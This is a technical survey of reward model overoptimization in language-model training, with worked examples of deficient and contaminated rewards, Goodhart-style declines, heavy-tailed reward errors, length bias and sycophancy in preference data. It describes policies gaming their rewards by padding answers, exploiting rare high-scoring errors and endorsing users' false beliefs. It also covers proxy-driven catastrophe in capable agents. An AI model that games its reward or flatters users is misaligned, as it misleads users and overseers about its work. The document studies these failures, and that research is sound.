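Suppose that accuracy (a), caution (c) and length (s) each have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the base policy's responses. Caution means admitting doubt where the evidence is weak. Length has no value of its own.

When the features are jointly normal and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the weak-pressure formula is exact at every pressure. The height of the standard bell curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying it by e^(bx) gives a curve proportional to e^(−(x−b)²/2), which is the same bell moved b to the right. With several features, each mean moves by b times the feature's covariance with the reward, and the spreads and correlations stay the same. The KL divergence is ½b² times the variance of the reward.

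| Reward | Target | Correlation | Change in accuracy | Change in caution | Change in length | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a + c | None | +b | 0 | 0 | +b |
| a + 2s | a + c | None | +b | 0 | +2b | +b |
| a + 2s | a + c | −0.6 between c and s | +b | −1.2b | +2b | −0.2b |
| a | a + 2c | −0.6 between a and c | +b | −0.6b | 0 | −0.2b |

The reward in the first row is deficient because it leaves out caution. Optimizing it improves accuracy and leaves caution unchanged, so the only loss is the improvement in caution that a complete reward would have brought.

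In the second row, length rises twice as fast as accuracy. The target still rises by b, but this takes five times as much KL from the base policy, because the variance of a + 2s is 5, compared with 1 for a. At equal KL, b is smaller by a factor of √5, so the target gains 45% as much as in the first row. The gain from best-of-N shrinks by the same proportion. With N = 16, the highest reward is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting on accuracy alone therefore raises accuracy by 1.77, while selecting on a + 2s raises accuracy by 0.79 and length by 1.58.

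Contamination does more damage in the third row, where longer responses tend to be less cautious. The push toward length lowers caution by 1.2b, which outweighs the gain in accuracy. The fourth row has no contaminant. Accurate responses there tend to be less cautious, and the reward ignores caution, which counts double in the target, so deficiency alone lowers the target by 0.2b.

Optimization therefore raises a contaminant directly, but it harms a missing part of the target only if that part trades off against something the model rewards. If caution and accuracy were positively correlated, rewarding accuracy alone would raise both.

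Optimization can reduce a contaminant that the reward favours if the contaminant is negatively correlated with other rewarded traits. Suppose the reward is 2a + s, where a is accuracy and s is length, and the two have a correlation of −0.6. Length then changes by b(1 − 1.2) = −0.2b. A trait with no weight in the reward can also rise. If the reward is a and length has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, length rises by 0.5b, so growth during training does not prove that a trait contaminates the reward.

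The example also shows what overall relevance can predict. At a KL divergence of K, the target gains

√(2K) × standard deviation of the target × correlation between reward and target

The square of that correlation is the reward's relevance. Two rewards with the same relevance and positive correlations raise the target equally at the same KL, whatever their faults. Suppose the target is a + c, where a is accuracy, c is caution, and both are independent of each other and of length, s. The deficient reward a and the contaminated reward a + c + 1.41s each have a relevance of 0.5, so at a KL of 0.5 each raises the target by one point. The first raises accuracy by 1, while the second raises accuracy and caution by 0.5 each and length by 0.71. In this setting, knowing the kind of fault helps predict which traits will change, but it doesn't improve a forecast of the target once we know the relevance.

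### Selecting long responses and learning to pad

All of these formulas describe a policy that only changes how often the base policy's responses appear. This matters when a contaminant is correlated with a feature the reward omits. Suppose again that the target is accuracy plus useful detail, that the reward is accuracy plus 0.6 times length, and that length has a correlation of 0.6 with detail. Pressure b raises accuracy by b, length by 0.6b and detail by 0.36b. The target therefore rises by 1.36b, compared with b if length and detail were uncorrelated, because the base policy's longer responses usually contain more detail.

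A policy can also get longer responses by padding them, which raises the reward without adding detail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) draw this distinction in general terms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant separate selection, in which someone keeps the cases that score well, from intervention, in which someone changes the system that produces the scores. Their simplest intervention is "metric manipulation", as when a teacher raises students' grades without the students having learned anything more.

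Best-of-N only selects among the base policy's responses. Reinforcement learning would do much the same if it reached the ideal solution exactly, because that solution only reweights those responses. In practice, it adjusts parameters that affect many responses together. For example, making the policy slightly less likely to stop lengthens all its responses, including those that need no more detail. The correlation between length and detail in the base policy's responses may then overstate how much detail the extra length will add. Even the ideal solution gives only limited protection against padding, because the base policy writes some padded responses by chance and strong optimization can make them common.

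### When one part of the job crowds out another

Economists and management scholars studied measures that omit part of the goal long before reward models existed. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gives examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalized the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for instance, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture. In such cases, the employer may do better with a small bonus or a fixed salary.

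Competition for effort has the same role as the negative correlation between accuracy and caution in the worked example. A small bonus corresponds to a large β, which keeps the policy close to where it started. But the worker faces a trade-off because hours are limited, whereas the trade-off in the example comes from correlations in the responses that the base policy happens to write.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the idea of the limited resource to AI. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources limit how much of everything the world can contain. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on that proxy. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute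 will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a better score.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not disastrous if the minimum is tolerable or the attribute is unimportant. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually takes the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, when the costs and benefits of the attributes add up, each attribute gives less and less benefit relative to its cost as it increases, and costs do not shrink toward zero.

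Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

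Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below zero. Total value is then 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises, because these attributes start low and take few resources to increase. It peaks at 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The proxy has no contaminant, and its omission of diversity and well-being does no harm until the total peaks.

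How well this describes a language model depends on whether a real resource limits its responses. In an answer of fixed length, more space for examples leaves less for caveats. But a base policy may be far from its limit, and better reasoning might make its answers both more accurate and clearer about uncertainty. The theorems also concern optimization that continues indefinitely, whereas developers eventually stop training and usually also penalize KL divergence.

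Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the person's welfare does. Alternatively, the person can regularly replace the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly between updates. Content designers, for example, could add diversity to the proxy when diversity became scarce.

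In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider far more capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes will do worse than an untrained one unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what counts as good. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces value. One condition is that most outcomes the agent could bring about are much worse than the present, which is more plausible for an agent that can act widely in the world than for a model that writes a single answer.

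### Why the target can rise and then fall

In the worked example, the target either rises or falls in a straight line as pressure increases. At any pressure b, a slight increase changes a trait at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward among the responses the policy writes at that pressure. Normal distributions keep the same covariances as they move, so the rate is constant. For the target to rise and then fall, its covariance with the reward must start positive and become negative.

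Random error of the ordinary kind does not cause this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward equal to the target plus independent, normally distributed noise. For each extra point of reward, the target rises on average by

Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of each point gained is real improvement. The fraction is always positive, so noise makes optimization less effective but never lowers the target.

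Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a rise and fall in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target and called it the "gold" model. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. The score rose at first and later fell, both under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gains in gold score:

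best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using N up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More training data also helped.

Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. It acted like stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so comparisons at equal KL are fair only within one method.

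Every label in this experiment was correct by the gold model's standard, so the decline came from what the small models failed to learn rather than from careless or biased raters. The experiment could not detect harm from the errors that real raters make, because it had no standard other than the gold score to measure against.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within that data, the reward model might learn to favour length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. A small change to the worked example produces this effect. Let the target be a + s − s²/4, so that length now has value of its own but extra length does harm once s exceeds 2. Only about 2% of the base policy's responses are that long. Among the base policy's responses,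 s² is uncorrelated with s, so the best reward that is a weighted sum of accuracy and length is a + s, which accounts for 94% of the variance in the target.

Training on this reward raises accuracy and length by b each, which changes the target by 2b − b²/4. The KL divergence is b², so if d is its square root, the change is d(2 − d/4), the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. The target peaks at a KL of 16 and returns to its starting value at 64. The example shows that optimizing a reward with excellent relevance on ordinary responses can still lead to a decline in the target, but it does not prove that curvature caused Gao and colleagues' results.

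It is hard to say whether length contaminates this reward, because the answer depends on which responses we examine. Extra length improves nearly all of the base policy's responses, so it is correct to reward it. After heavy training, most responses are so long that more length makes them worse, so the reward's weight on length has the wrong sign.

A decline alone doesn't identify the kind of fault either, since the recommendation system showed the same rise and fall with a purely deficient proxy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the failure on unfamiliar responses can also be seen as the proxy failing to depend on relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

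*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same pattern of decline for methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted this decline well when GPT-4's judgements served as the target. Correcting for length changed how the policy's win rate varied with KL but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only fault. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL, relied more heavily on length.

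The amount of preference data also limits how much pressure is useful. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias assume that the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution and that the reward is learned from M comparisons. They prove that the gain in quality can grow no faster than about the square root of the pressure K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The limit from K is √(2K) standard deviations, equal to the gain that a perfectly relevant reward achieves in the worked example. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more pressure brings no reliable gain.

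They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. With error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted about equally well. Taken literally, the square-root law means that doubling the attainable gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The law treats all errors alike, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to direct extra data at a missing feature or at a contaminant.

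### When rare errors dominate

The target can also decline because a few bad responses score extremely well. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as a mixture of a response's true quality, q, and a spurious feature, s:

reward = αq + (1 − α)s

Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of responses with quality q by two factors, e^(bαq) and the average of e^(b(1−α)s) among those responses. If the spurious feature s has the same distribution at every level of quality, the second factor is constant and cancels out. Quality then rises as it would under a weaker reward of αq alone. If the distribution differs, the second factor can be larger for bad responses, and under high optimization pressure it can outweigh the first.

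Suppose that α is ½ and that half of the base policy's responses are good (q = 1) and half bad (q = 0). Good responses never have the spurious feature and always score 0.5. Nine in ten bad responses also lack it and score 0, but the other tenth have s = 4 and score 2. Good responses have the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.2, so weak pressure helps. At b = 0.5, 52% of responses are good. The share is back to 50% at b = 1 and falls to 30% at b = 2, because the high-scoring bad responses make up a growing share of the output.

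Shapira and colleagues give a similar warning about their covariance rule. The gap in average reward determines the direction of change only while optimization pressure is weak. As pressure grows, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse that direction. The reward in this example would have passed an audit that compares average rewards.

How much harm optimization can do depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the target plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and the target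 is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the base policy on the target.

The proof works by making one kind of extreme response slightly more common. Suppose the probability that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Then only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such responses to 1% adds about 15 points to the average reward, with a KL of only 0.15. Raising the share of responses that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points, with a KL of about 0.0003. Almost every response stays as it was, so the target barely moves while the average reward rises substantially. A KL penalty gives little protection because the policy can get the extra reward with a very small KL.

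Light-tailed errors are safer if they are independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the target rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and deficiency violates it. If the target is a + c and the reward is a, the error is −c, which is most negative for the responses that score highest on caution. The theorem therefore covers contaminants unrelated to quality but not missing parts of the target.

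Even errors that average zero at every level of quality may not be safe. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward measures it perfectly except within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds large normal errors. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range, so strict selection ends up with responses no more than one standard deviation above average. (The paper gives the limit as the average itself, but higher quality also raises the reward, so selection favours the top of the range.)

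To see what real errors look like, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. The evidence on Starling was less clear for random strings of tokens. The researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be more than 13.

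Light tails in these models make it harder to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found, because light-tailed errors should not cause a decline if they are independent of response quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that responses with large errors tend to be worse. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

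Some faults are also more likely than others to produce heavy-tailed errors. A missing feature adds nothing to the reward, so it can't create extreme scores. Those have to come from a contaminant, or from a relevant feature whose extreme values the reward overstates. Capping the reward removes the danger, and a rubric with a fixed maximum score is already capped. But a cap can introduce a fault of its own when extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose capped reward would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

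## Is length bias contamination?

Experiments support treating only part of length bias as contamination. The invented examples so far could assume that extra length has no value, but researchers often assume the same about real answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that raise their scores by writing more, "independent of substantive improvements in helpfulness, accuracy, or faithfulness". On that account, length bias is pure contamination.

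### Rewards that rise with length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies in three settings, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange decided which of two technical answers counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, and the worse one came from a prompt that asked for unhelpful output, for example.

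| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the base policy with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight base-policy responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |
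| Training pairs whose preferred response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the second row, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bins by length and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from moving to longer bins. The 2% figure for the within-bin share is unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bins held answers from both the trained and base policies. When the KL penalty was three times as large, more bins held answers from both, and the within-bin share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because length was capped and the base policy's answers were already near the cap.

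The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and was highest at a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI models, liked the results about as much as those of ordinary training. The judges do not seem to have simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight base-policy answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than the base policy, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time.

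Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from writing repetitive text and pushed it toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. So a policy that learns to write longer answers does not always pad them, at least while it stays close to the base policy.

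### What a correlation with length means

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found weaker correlations of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39 for three other reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset.

The correlation between reward and length depends both on the weight that a reward model gives to length and on how much else the model has learned. If a model had learned only a small, correct weight on length, its reward would have a correlation of 1 with length. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model agreed with people's choices on only 61.5% of test pairs, so deficiency may explain much of its 0.72 correlation.

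The labels alone don't explain the correlation between reward and length either. WebGPT had the highest correlation of the three datasets, though its labels were the most evenly balanced between longer and shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that the two responses in most pairs kept similar scores. Where the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. The models had trouble learning from most of the data and relied on the easy pairs, which could be decided by length.

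Some of the countermeasures that Singhal and colleagues tried changed how the policy was trained: a heavier KL penalty, a deduction for length, discarding long responses, and rescaling the rewards. Several runs failed to train. In the best case, rescaling on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as well (49% against 50%), so the extra hundred tokens had apparently added little that they valued.

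Other experiments changed the reward model's data. Balancing the pairs so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one lowered the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the base policy's and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

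The most suggestive countermeasure targeted relevance to the prompt rather than length. The researchers added pairs in which a response to the right prompt beat a response to some other prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly. Teaching the model to consider relevance, which it had neglected, seems to have reduced its dependence on length. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a new source of variation in the reward would lower the correlation even if the weight on length stayed the same.

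### Do people like longer answers?

An experimenter can estimate the weight on length more accurately by changing only the length of an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions and then shorten them again, so that both the long and short versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same kind of pairs.

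The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The gap was just as wide for needless jargon, which the models preferred in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. For answers rewritten as lists, the two rates were about equal.

This comparison helps locate the source of a contaminant. If people choose padded answers more often than the answers deserve, the labels are already contaminated. If the reward model favors padded answers more often than people do, the excess comes from somewhere else, such as the fitting or the choice of pairs. Here people mostly disliked the extra length, so the 26-point gap is hard to attribute to their taste. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, length also correlated with the recorded choices about as strongly as it did with people's choices between the rewrites.

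The study has some weaknesses. The people who judged the rewrites were not the ones who had labelled the Skywork data, and they agreed with each other less about length than about any other trait. The longer rewrites also added information. In the paper's sample pair, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version specifies at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. If anything, the added information should have made people like the longer versions more.

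Labels from AI raters may be worse in this respect. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial models as judges, and the models' judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

But raters do reward length in ordinary responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from the PRISM dataset. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. That was the largest weight of the twelve features they measured, and it remained after they adjusted for the other eleven and for which model wrote the response. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative.

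These findings are compatible. The median PRISM response had only 57 words, and an extra sentence in a response that short often adds information. Responses whose lengths differ naturally also tend to differ in content, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' longer versions were supposed to contain nothing new. PRISM's raters may have been rewarding the content that came with the length.

None of Chen and colleagues' features measures whether a response is correct, so the raters may have been wrong to think that longer responses were more factual. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical questions, reports that the preferred answers were systematically longer but not better on the criteria that mattered for safety. If the target is clinical safety, length contaminated those preferences.

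### Reward models that overcorrect

Developers have since tried to train length bias out of reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to about 477 words.

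An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, could not tell the original solutions apart and scored the correct one higher 49.5% of the time. After the expansion, this rose to 83.7%. This is clearly contamination, since the extra words did not make the solution more correct. The four newer models instead favoured the correct solution less often when it was long (56% to 71% of the time) than when it was short (75% to 85%).

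Rewards from some of these newer models still rise with length across the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench 2. The correlation was 0.27 for one and 0.37 for another, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. A reward can therefore correlate positively with length even though padding lowers it. Correlations over many prompts also mix questions that need long answers with questions that don't. Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and for such responses the correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, on a different set of prompts.

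The length of a policy's answers can mislead in the same way. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant of the training that rescaled the rewards raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

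But the reward may not have caused all of the growth. The training used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO itself lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.

### Where length helps

The best argument for treating length as relevant is that detail takes more words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of a response into its desirability, which includes traits such as relevance and logic, and its "information mass", or how much information it gives the reader. In its experiment, answers written to be detailed beat answers written without instructions, which beat concise ones. The judges were language models, so their own bias toward length may have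 helped the detailed answers.

Length does not help on every task. Shen and colleagues trained a policy to summarize posts, with and without a KL penalty. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones by 58% to 42%, as one would expect, since brevity is part of the goal of summarizing.

The right weight for length also depends on the question and the person asking it. In PRISM, participants gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight in later ones. If a reward model uses one weight for everyone, that weight will be wrong for many users, even if it is right on average.

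Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy made reward models favour longer answers less often, but did not clearly improve their ability to tell which longer answers deserved to win. They trained the models further on 1,000 extra pairs in which the longer answer lost. The share of pairs in which the models chose the longer answer fell from 60% to about 45%, closer to people's 34%. Disagreement with the majority of raters fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

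### What debiasing should remove

A fixed deduction per word assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve instead. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to predict its rewards from response length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. They then trained the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with this curve, which they refitted as the model changed.

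With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs in which people had chosen the longer response, and rose from 57% to 66% on pairs in which they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses. After a correction for GPT-4's length bias as a judge, it preferred this method's picks to the base policy's answers 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary reward model's picks and 69.2% for those made with a straight-line penalty. This method's picks were also shorter than the ordinary model's, at 125 tokens against 148.

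In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the causal standard that changing only a response's length should not change its reward. Responses that differ only in length are hard to obtain, so they use a weaker condition that they can check on ordinary data. They sort responses into bins by length and add a training penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. In their experiments, policies trained this way generally achieved higher win rates over the base policy than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A stronger penalty on differences between bins also moved shorter responses up the ranking.

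Both methods push toward a reward that does not vary with length at all. This demands more than that padding should earn nothing. In the earlier example, where the target is accuracy plus detail (A + D) and detail has a correlation of 0.6 with length (L), even a perfect reward has a correlation of 0.42 with length. Subtracting everything that length predicts leaves

A + D − 0.6L

This reward is uncorrelated with length, but it accounts for only 82% of the variance in the target instead of all of it. It also deducts 1.2 points for two standard deviations of padding, although padding does no harm in this example. The results suggest that such a correction can still improve a badly contaminated reward, but it will tend to overshoot. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend partly on length. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing the bins separately within preferred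 and rejected responses, which allows the preferred ones to be longer on average.

### Three parts of length bias

Length bias is probably partly contamination, partly length standing in for unmeasured detail, and partly misweighting. This division is not standard in the literature, but experiments could measure each part.

Suppose an experimenter pads responses without adding content, and the reward rises by 0.9 points for each standard deviation of length. The experimenter then trains a second reward model on the same choices, but also gives it a trusted rating of how much useful detail each response contains. If padding now raises the reward by only 0.3 points, the other 0.6 was a symptom of deficiency, because length was standing in for detail that the first model could not measure. A length penalty would suppress that part of the effect without improving the model's ability to measure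 detail.

How much of the remaining 0.3 points is contamination depends on whether length has any value of its own. Judges who check the content of each answer can compare the padded and unpadded versions. If they find the padded ones no better, the whole 0.3 is contamination. Ordinary raters could then compare the same pairs to show how much of it was already in the labels.

But the careful judges might find a longer explanation of the same facts easier to follow, and value the extra length at 0.1 points. Length would then belong to the target, and the reward would misweight it by giving it three times its proper weight. Since the value of length changes with the task and with how long the answer already is, the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison at several lengths and for several kinds of prompt. For example, a reward that peaks at 400 words misweights length if the judges'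 ratings peak at 150, even if both rise at first.

The newer models in Fein and colleagues' test appear to be misweighted in the other direction, giving too much weight to brevity. Readers may reasonably prefer a short mathematics solution, but not so strongly that a short wrong solution should score higher than a long correct one.

Rating detail is the hardest of these measurements. If the ratings are unreliable, length will still act as a proxy for the detail they miss, and the experimenter will mistake this remaining effect of length for contamination. None of these studies made all three measurements on the same reward model, so the relative sizes of the parts are unknown.

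## Where does sycophancy enter the reward?

Like length, agreement with the user often accompanies a good answer, because users are often right. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the probability that a response endorses a false belief the user has signaled in the prompt. They exclude errors that a model would make without any hint from the user.

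Other researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly, to cover emotional validation, excessive praise, uncritical moral approval or reluctance to push back, even when no factual claim is involved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) study "inappropriate agreement", which includes endorsing a preference or self-assessment that warrants some pushback.

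### What raters chose

Sycophancy is usually blamed on raters, and the best-known evidence for this is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted raters' choices from a weighted sum of these features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

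Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The analysis relied on GPT-4's judgments to control for truthfulness, so where GPT-4 misjudged the facts, some of the effect attributed to agreement may have come from truthfulness.

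Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model grade how agreeable the responses were in samples from three preference datasets. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
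|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are modest, and the most common result in every dataset was a tie. Agreeing with valid claims is not a fault. On invalid claims, raters who valued correction should produce a clearly negative margin, but the margins in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are near zero. Raters there may have missed the errors, or their preferences for agreement and for truth may have cancelled out. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) is the only dataset in which raters clearly favoured agreement with invalid claims.

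### From choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out when such choices make a reward model favour agreement. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can create a reward gap between the two groups. The size of the gap depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

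B = average of ln(P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins))

The average covers mixed pairs of the base policy's responses. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce raters' choices exactly and data are unlimited, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. When B is positive, the covariance rule implies that weak optimization increases sycophancy.

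Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the mild responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so

B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

The gap is negative because a few large losses outweigh many narrow wins, but it gives little protection. Optimization soon makes the absurd responses rare, and the mild ones still score above the corrections. If half of the base policy's responses agree with the user, a pressure of b = 1 raises that share to 57%. In this example, B predicts the wrong direction at any pressure above about 0.1.

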